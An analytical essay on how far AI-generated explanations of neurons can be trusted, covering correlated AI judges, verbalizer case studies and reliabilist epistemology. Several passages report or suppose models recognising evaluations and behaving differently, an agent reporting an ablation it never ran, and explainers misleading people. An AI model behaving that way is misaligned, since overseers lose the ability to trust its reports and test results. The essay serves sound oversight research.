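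Nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models are also more similar to good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An explainer could also get higher marks from a judge similar to it, even one made by a different company.

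These two studies used models that are now old. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones on choosing the better of two answers. They measured the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much statistical information as

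*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

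As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. (The formula describes how precisely the judges' votes estimate an average. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.)

Hard questions don't seem to explain these shared errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models found each question, the correlation among leading models barely changed. Judges from different companies were also about as correlated as three Gemini models were. But the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Combining five small judges with six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. The GPT, Claude and Grok trio did better, at 93.3%, so greater independence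 doesn't always make up for less accurate judges.

All these studies count a model's disagreement with a reference answer as an error, but the reference answer may sometimes be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, along with shared training and a tendency to read instructions too literally. None of the four studies asked models to judge explanations of neurons, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Researchers can measure it by running several judges on the same testbed, in which the researchers know which explanations are wrong.

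### Different seeds, different features

The easiest way to check a result is to run the same method again with a different random seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. If the result changes, it probably depends on the seed as well as on the subject model.

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of the features were shared. An accurate label for one of the other features describes something that another SAE trained in the same way might not contain.

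The remaining 70% aren't necessarily false. One SAE might have a feature for German cities and another for capital cities, and both could be reasonable ways to divide the same activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful breakdown of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The 30% that appear in both aren't guaranteed to be real either, because two SAEs of the same design can have the same bias. Neurons avoid part of this problem, since they belong to the subject model and don't change when researchers rerun their tools.

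Circuits can have a similar problem. In the XOR example above, from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of more than 500 interpretations per circuit. They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them, and again found several that passed the tests. These explanations describe different computations, and a research team that found only one of them would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

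If two teams each picked one of the 85 circuits at random, they would choose the same one about 1% of the time. If they did agree, it might be because the network relies on that circuit, or because both teams used a search that starts at the output and stops at the first circuit that works. To tell these explanations apart, the second team should use a different search method.

### The replies in Russian

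When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian or another language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a verbalizer to find a possible cause, then confirmed it in the training data. The strength of their evidence depends on what each step had in common with the verbalizer.

In one transcript, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have given the model or the verbalizer this idea. But the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

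The researchers then looked at five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. A simple text search showed that the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that just tended to mention foreign languages wouldn't have produced this pattern.

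The researchers therefore suspected, and later found, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. These examples are much better evidence than a second verbalizer would have been. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject model, so it could have the same tendency to infer that people are Russian. The training examples can't have that tendency, and anyone can read them. The guess was also quite specific. A large training set probably contains many kinds of errors, so a search for "something odd about Russian" might well have found one by chance, but finding English prompts with untranslated answers by chance is much less likely.

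The data gives a good reason why the model would learn to look for signs of another language. But it doesn't show whether the model represented "this user is a native Russian speaker" or "this text is a translation from Russian", because the same examples could have taught it either. Researchers could test whether the faulty examples caused the behaviour by removing them, retraining the model and seeing whether it still switches languages.

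### A tool with the wrong answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the verbalizer with another interpretability method. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and then relied on its own answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer.

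The second method was an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own. This supports the verbalizer's explanation that the model had calculated the answer in advance, but not the references to deception, since features about the digits of a number have nothing to do with honesty. Agreement between two methods supports only the part of the explanation that both cover.

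Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no second method that could observe whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, so they changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's awareness of being tested, and rewrote tests to be more realistic. The verbalizer's descriptions changed as expected each time. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude.

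These results make it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random. But all three comparisons use the same verbalizer, so any systematic error in it would affect all of them. For example, the activations might encode only the format of a benchmark problem, and the verbalizer, itself a language model, might recognise the format and add that the problem is a test. Its descriptions would then change in the right direction even if the subject model had never inferred that it was being tested.

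### Two teams on the readability of neurons

In November 2026, two teams reported within two weeks of each other that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. The teams were Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, and Shone and Dunlap in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

| | Goodfire | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts | Open models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is dense |
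| Main evidence | Ablating weak activations, tracing which neurons affect each other, and predicting activations from descriptions | Reading what neurons add to the output, switching them off, and moving their outputs to other layers |
| Main finding | Most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest | In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once |

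Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what a neuron adds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Even when a model spreads its recall of a fact over many neurons, most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

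The two teams used different models and experiments, which supports their shared conclusion. A quirk of one mixture-of-experts model wouldn't affect Llama, and a flaw in Goodfire's descriptions wouldn't affect an experiment that moves a neuron's output to another layer. Arora and colleagues also found evidence in favour of neurons in January 2026, well before either team published.

But the two teams had a lot in common:

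- They studied the same kind of part, neurons in the MLP blocks of language models.
- They relied on language models for some of the work. Goodfire had research agents write the descriptions and a judge test them. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used automated descriptions to choose neurons, sometimes with a Claude agent.
- They published after Cammarata's widely read essay, which estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Cammarata is also one of the authors of the Goodfire paper, so the essay and the paper don't count as separate sources.
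- They judged neurons mainly by what they do in the network, rather than by whether the texts that make them fire look alike.

Of these, the change in standard matters most. The "John" neuron fires for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel, so it looks incoherent under the older standard, which judges a neuron by what makes it fire. It looks coherent under the new standard, which judges a neuron by what it adds, because it adds "John" both times. The new standard may well be better, since what a neuron adds is what affects the rest of the network. But some of the change from pessimism to optimism comes from the standard, so two teams that both adopted it would both become more optimistic, much as Wade's models agreed because of their shared assumptions.

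The J-lens could also make neurons look simpler than they are. It detects concepts that the model can put into words, so it might miss a neuron's second contribution if no obvious word describes it.

The two main findings are also different claims. Suppose a neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative and something about boats when it is positive. It never adds both at once, so it would count as tidy in the Fellows' study, but Goodfire would probably find two functions. Each team's figures therefore rest mostly on its own work. Together, they support the looser conclusion that neurons are worth studying directly. The teams could get closer agreement by applying their methods to each other's neurons and comparing the results neuron by neuron.

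### When methods disagree

Agreement is good evidence only if the methods are independent, but disagreement can be informative even if they aren't. If two judges give opposite verdicts on an explanation, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of explanations, and their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, then

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*

so at least one judge is wrong at least *d*/2 of the time. The two independent judges in the earlier example would disagree on about 25% of explanations, which means that at least one has an error rate of 12.6% or more. (Both are in fact wrong 16% of the time.) Nobody needs to know which explanations are right to work this out. But two judges that never disagree could both be perfect or could be making all the same mistakes.

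This works for verdicts because an explanation can't be both right and wrong by the same standard, but two different explanations can both be right. The measurements in inneratom-ai's post, *LLMs are not already clean*, don't conflict with Cammarata's, although the posts' titles contradict each other. Most neurons could each have one clear function even if a large model uses too many neurons at once for anyone to follow.

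The rigged calculation can also be explained at different levels. One explanation is that Opus 4.6 relied more on its own arithmetic than on the tool, and another is that features for "ends with 91" influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92". The second could be a more detailed account of the first. A judge that compared only the wording might report that the two methods disagreed.

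Researchers can test whether two explanations conflict by looking for an experiment where they predict different results. "Colorado" and "states in the American West" conflict because only the second predicts that the neuron will fire on a passage about Utah. For the calculation, one possible explanation is that the model planned to deceive the user, and another is that it only noticed the discrepancy as it answered. If there was a plan, signs of deception should appear before the answer. The verbalizer's output mentioned deception only at the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues favour the second explanation. But the evidence about timing comes only from the verbalizer, so it would be worth checking with a method that doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

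## Trusting the explainer's track record or each explanation

Suppose an explainer labels a neuron "Colorado", and nobody has checked whether the neuron activates on a passage about Denver or steered the model with it. Someone might still believe the label because the explainer's earlier labels were nearly always right. On the *reliabilist* view this can be enough, because an explanation is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. On the *case-by-case* view, the label needs evidence of its own that someone can assess, such as the neuron's activations on new texts.

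The case-by-case view has its roots in evidentialism. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that the quality of a person's evidence determines whether their belief is justified. Evidentialists can still count track records as evidence. If 95 of an explainer's last 100 neuron labels were right, that is evidence that the next one will be right. The case-by-case view is stricter because it requires evidence about the particular neuron being labeled.

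### A process that is usually right

Goldman (1979) argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. This explains why we consider beliefs justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to truth, but not when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error. The process doesn't have to be perfect, and the person doesn't have to know that it is reliable or be able to defend the belief. For example, someone who learned a fact from a good source and has forgotten the source can still be justified in believing it.

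Goldman requires reasoning to be only *conditionally* reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are, because even perfect reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises. A research agent that reasons well will still write false explanations if its tools read activations from the wrong layer, so a track record reflects the reliability of both the agent and its tools.

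Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. Under their *computational reliabilism*, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek give four sources of reasons to think a simulation is reliable. They don't discuss AI explainers, but each source has a rough equivalent.

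| Source | For a simulation | For an explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements | The agent's code runs the experiment it is supposed to run, and its labels predict real activations |
| Robustness analysis | Differently built simulations give the same result | Different methods give the same explanation |
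| History of successes and failures | The techniques have worked before | Earlier explanations turned out to be right |
| Expert knowledge | Experts approve the assumptions and find the results plausible | Interpretability researchers find the explanation plausible |

Of these sources, Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself and verification and validation stronger. Experts matter more, though, in fields like climate science, where there is little data to compare results with. There may also be little data for checking claims about why a language model gave an answer, so experts may matter more there too.

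Durán and Formanek also ask for more than Goldman, who requires only that the process is in fact reliable. They want reasons to think so, and those reasons have to come from reliable sources too. For example, nobody should trust a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated if its random number generator doesn't produce random numbers. This creates a chain of reliable processes, and they say they can't answer where it ends. So computational reliabilism is a useful way to organise the evidence for an explainer's reliability, but it doesn't stop the regress.

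### Instruments and experts

People rely on thermometers without checking each reading, and on doctors without checking each diagnosis. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that neither kind of trust extends to neural networks.

Some instruments rely on a physical process. Radiation causes an electrical charge in a Geiger counter whether or not the user knows why. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified things, but they could test where a telescope worked, and light would keep behaving the same way. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure based on principles that people understand. A neural network's output doesn't depend on a physical link to the thing it describes, and nobody can state the principles it learned in training.

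Experts have reasons that other people can assess. A physicist may believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but this is sound only if there is a proof that somebody can check. Duede argues that even if neural networks have reasons for their outputs, nobody can evaluate those reasons. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out.

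The argument is more convincing for one-shot labels than for research agents. When an agent swaps "Colorado" for "Ohio" in a sentence and the neuron's activation drops, the result supports the label whether or not it is the agent's real reason for writing it. Anyone can rerun the two sentences, so an experiment log can provide some of the support that a proof gives the mathematician. Duede also accepts that a network's opacity doesn't matter when people can verify its outputs independently, as they can with many claims about when a neuron fires. Although nobody understands everything AlphaFold2 learned, biologists rely on its predictions of protein shapes because competent researchers have tested it thoroughly.

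The comparison with experts has another weakness. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that the trust scientists place in each other makes sense only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions. A scientist who invents data can lose their career, but an AI research agent that reports an ablation it never ran has nothing comparable to lose, so any responsibility has to lie with the people who use it.

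### Which process the record belongs to

Anyone who relies on a track record has to decide which cases count towards it. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. One could describe the process that produced his belief as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different success rate.

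An explainer's process can also be described in different ways, such as "a language model explains part of a network", "this agent explains neurons", or "this agent explains neurons in the last ten layers of Qwen3-32B". The choice can change whether the explainer counts as reliable. Parkhamchuk and Payne found 31 of 50 automated explanations acceptable (62%). Every automated method they tried failed on features about the output, and these accounted for seven of the failures. The rate for the other 43 features was 72%. An explanation of an output feature therefore comes from a process that is right 62% of the time, and also from one that is almost never right.

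Defining the process very narrowly doesn't help. If the process is "this agent explains this neuron today", it has happened only once, so its record is either 100% or 0%.

One reply is that the right definition includes the procedure and whatever conditions affect its accuracy, such as the lighting when Smith looks at the tree. For an explainer, these would include the model version, the prompt, the tools, and the kind of neuron. Goldman's more relaxed reply is that someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can reasonably call her technique reliable without being able to specify it. That seems right for more shots of the same kind, but watching those shots wouldn't tell them how well she shoots from the halfway line.

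Researchers can split a track record by any factor they know affects the error rate, but they soon run out of cases. If they divide 300 checked explanations into 30 groups of ten, a group with no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 26%. They therefore have to choose between a precise estimate for a mixed group and a rough one for the group they care about.

The record also needs a time period. Weather forecasts are better than they were 20 years ago, so including old results would make today's forecasts look worse than they are. An explainer can change much faster because a company may replace its underlying model overnight.

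### Checking a fuel gauge against itself

The *bootstrapping problem* concerns where the track record comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it shows "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right, and eventually that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is accurate, every step in her reasoning is reliable, but her test, like the eyesight test described earlier, gives her no evidence that the gauge is reliable.

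This is a problem for any theory that lets people rely on a source before showing that it is reliable, but theories that forbid such reliance risk widespread scepticism. One reply is to rule out only *no-lose investigations*, which could never count against the idea being tested. Roxanne's investigation is one, because she never compares the gauge with anything else.

An explainer that approves its own labels is in Roxanne's position, but the problem is easier to overlook when a similar model compiles the record. Suppose 70% of an explainer's labels are right, and a judge with many of the same blind spots accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The recorded success rate is

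0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 90.5%

If only half of the labels were right, the recorded success rate would still be 87.5%. It would have fallen by only three percentage points, while the real success rate would have fallen by 20. The investigation could in principle show that the explainer is unreliable, but it is unlikely to do so in practice.

To judge an explainer's track record, people need answers that don't come from the explainer. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) explains how they can get them without becoming experts themselves. Only a specialist can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If a forecaster keeps getting such predictions right, people can conclude that the forecaster knows something they don't. This works best for questions with many possible answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

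Researchers can check a prediction that a neuron will fire on a passage about Denver by running the passage. They could not check the verbalizer's suggestion about native Russian speakers until they found the faulty training data. A claim that a model privately regards a conversation as a test may never be checkable in this way. An explainer can therefore have an excellent record on claims about when neurons fire and almost no record on claims about what a model believes.

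It also matters who keeps the record. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. An AI company that publishes the success rate of its own explainer has a similar interest in the result.

### Reliability that nobody can recognise

An explainer could be reliable even if nobody has any reason to think so. The philosopher Laurence BonJour used a similar case in 1980 to object to reliabilism. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified because a reliable process produced it, but most people feel that it isn't.

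Suppose there are two new, untested explainers. One is right 99% of the time and the other 50%, but their labels look equally convincing. On the simple version of reliabilism, people are justified in believing the first explainer's labels but not the second's, even though they have the same information in both cases. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "justified", but it doesn't help someone decide whether to release a model based on these labels, because they can't tell which explainer they have.

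Some reliabilists reply that people keep a mental list of processes they know to be reliable or unreliable, and judge new ones by their resemblance to those on the list. Clairvoyance resembles telekinesis, so people reject Norman's belief. This may well describe how people judge, but it doesn't make their judgements right, since Norman's clairvoyance works. A new explainer could write like a trusted one and still be much less reliable.

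Durán and Formanek deal with the case better by requiring reasons to think a process is reliable. This loses some of reliabilism's appeal, because somebody has to collect and assess those reasons, but they only have to do so once for each process rather than once for each explanation.

Goldman also discusses someone who has a reason to doubt his memory. Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year aren't real. He has every reason to believe them but keeps trusting his memories, which are in fact accurate. Goldman thinks Jones's beliefs aren't justified, and adds a condition to the theory. Roughly, a belief from a reliable process isn't justified if another reliable process available to the person would have led them to give it up. The other process he mainly has in mind is making proper use of evidence the person already has, since nobody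 can be expected to collect all the evidence there is.

Suppose an agent labels a neuron "Colorado", but its log shows that the neuron didn't activate on three passages about Denver. Under Goldman's condition, someone who has read the log can't ignore this result and rely on the agent's track record. So even on a reliabilist view, evidence about one explanation can outweigh a good track record.

### Checking every explanation

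Most of these difficulties disappear on the case-by-case view. If someone has tested a label well, it matters little which process produced it or how often that process is right. Barez applies this kind of standard, counting an explanation as a failure if it makes users trust a wrong answer, no matter how satisfied they are with it.

Checking each explanation is difficult because large models have so many neurons. Even if a large team checked every neuron in a model like Gemma 3 27B, each member would see the evidence for only a small share of the labels and would have to trust colleagues for the rest.

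Scientists already rely on results they haven't checked themselves. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of light produces certain short-lived particles. About 50 physicists collected the data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved the particles. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig also observes that scientists don't repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems wrong.

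Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to believe that *someone else* has good reasons to believe it. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs. If the physicists' result counts as knowledge, then either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

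This argues strongly against requiring every user of an explanation to assess the evidence personally, but much less strongly for trusting an explainer's record, because Hardwig insists that the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, somebody examined the pictures. If an explainer writes a million labels, it may be that no person has examined the evidence for a particular one. A research agent's log could fill this gap if it shows that the agent did the experiments, but a one-shot label may have only a list of texts to support it.

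Hardwig doesn't count a reason to trust an expert as evidence for what the expert says. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this but agrees with Hardwig that experts have to depend on each other. If Almassi is right, trusting an explainer's track record is closer to trusting each explanation than it looks, because a well-established record would be evidence for each explanation, though weaker evidence than a direct test.

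Judging explanations case by case also relies partly on track records. Someone who tests the "Colorado" label relies on a program to read the neuron's activations and on their own ability to recognise a passage about Colorado. They trust both because both have usually been right.

### When a record carries over

People can establish an explainer's track record only on cases where they can find out whether its explanations are true. These cases, such as test networks whose circuits have two parts, tend to be simpler than the ones people care about. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

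Duede thinks past success can't by itself justify trust in neural networks. Researchers usually test a network on examples drawn from the same source as its training data. Several networks can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in real use. In many fields, unusual cases are common as a group, but each kind is rare, so a test set can include many of them and still miss most kinds.

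Even if an explainer doesn't change at all, its success rate can change because the mix of cases does. Suppose it is right about 95% of neurons that respond to an obvious topic and 40% of neurons that matter mainly for their output. If the test set is 90% topic neurons, its record is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5%

If only 20% of the neurons behind some dangerous behaviour are topic neurons, it will be right about

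0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 51%

Researchers who know the success rates and the new mix can correct for this, but not for kinds of neuron that never came up in testing. If an explainer is right 90% of the time on familiar kinds, and 30% of the new neurons are unfamiliar kinds, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

It is similarly unclear whether an explainer's track record applies to a new version of it. Goldman argues that if proven experts train other people, those people probably have comparable expertise. Doctors pass on methods that have worked for them, but a new AI model doesn't necessarily keep the previous one's methods. The ranking of models in the circuit-explaining study changed completely between built and natural networks, so even comparing two versions on test cases may not show which is better at real ones. Running both on the same known cases would still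 be sensible, since a drop in performance would be a clear warning.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this or acted on it, but Anthropic had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. If an explainer works more carefully when it suspects a test, its record on tests will be better than its ordinary work.

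The 96% figure came from a test of the model's alignment, and the rate could be quite different for explaining neurons. If it were the same, 500 test cases would include only about 20 in which the explainer didn't consider that it was in an evaluation, which is too few for a precise estimate, and those cases might be unusual in other ways. It matters most whether the explainer is equally suspicious during ordinary work, because if it is, suspicion alone gives no reason to expect that work to be worse than its test work.

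Researchers could reduce the difference by mixing cases with known answers into the explainer's normal workload. This should be easier for neuron labels than for most tasks, because one request to explain a neuron looks much like another. But an agent that looks inside a network might notice that a test network is suspiciously small or tidy.

An explainer could also mislead people on purpose. Its track record on cases they can check would then be weak evidence of how accurate it is when it has a reason to mislead them.

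### Records for most explanations and evidence for a few

People could rely on the explainer's track record for most labels and ask for evidence for a particular label when a mistake would be serious.

Durán discusses an objection to reliabilism that makes this policy attractive. An algorithm can make errors too rare to affect its statistics but serious enough that people should stop regarding it as reliable. Durán defends reliabilism by proposing conditions meant to prevent such errors. Nobody can yet guarantee that explainers will avoid them, and an explainer that is right 99.9% of the time could still mislabel the one neuron that detects a dangerous trigger.

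A simple calculation can help decide which explanations to check. Let *e* be the chance that an explanation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong explanation, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth doing if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A ten-minute check of an explanation by a person paid $50 an hour costs about $8. If 5% of explanations are wrong and the check catches 80% of mistakes, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $210. It probably isn't worthwhile for a label that only helps someone search for interesting neurons, but it certainly is for one that helps decide whether to release a model.

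The right value of *e* is uncertain because the record may not carry over. If the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, the threshold could be anywhere from about $1,000 down to $26. That range matters for explanations of moderate importance, but not for a release decision that could cost millions, where the check is worth doing at either rate. People often don't need to rely on the record for the explanations where it is least trustworthy.

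According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An explanation should have its own evidence if it could change the outcome of any of these or if it leads to a lasting change in the model. In Barez's proposed system, a doctor who spots a mistaken assumption can have an agent permanently edit the model, so a false explanation could make the model's answers worse for later patients too. Barez therefore wants the agent to verify the effects of each edit.

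Errors also build up when a conclusion depends on many explanations. If an argument that a model is safe depends on 20 labels, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. Goldman acknowledges that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole, but says our ordinary idea of justification developed without taking this into account.

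As with spot checks, people have to decide which explanations are important by measuring what the neurons do rather than reading the labels. They could also check labels that look odd, as Hardwig's scientists repeat an experiment when the result is important and seems wrong.

Checking an important explanation also adds to the explainer's record on the kind of case people care about most. Explanations that people already suspect are more likely to be wrong, so people should keep the results for randomly chosen explanations separate and use those results to decide how much to check.
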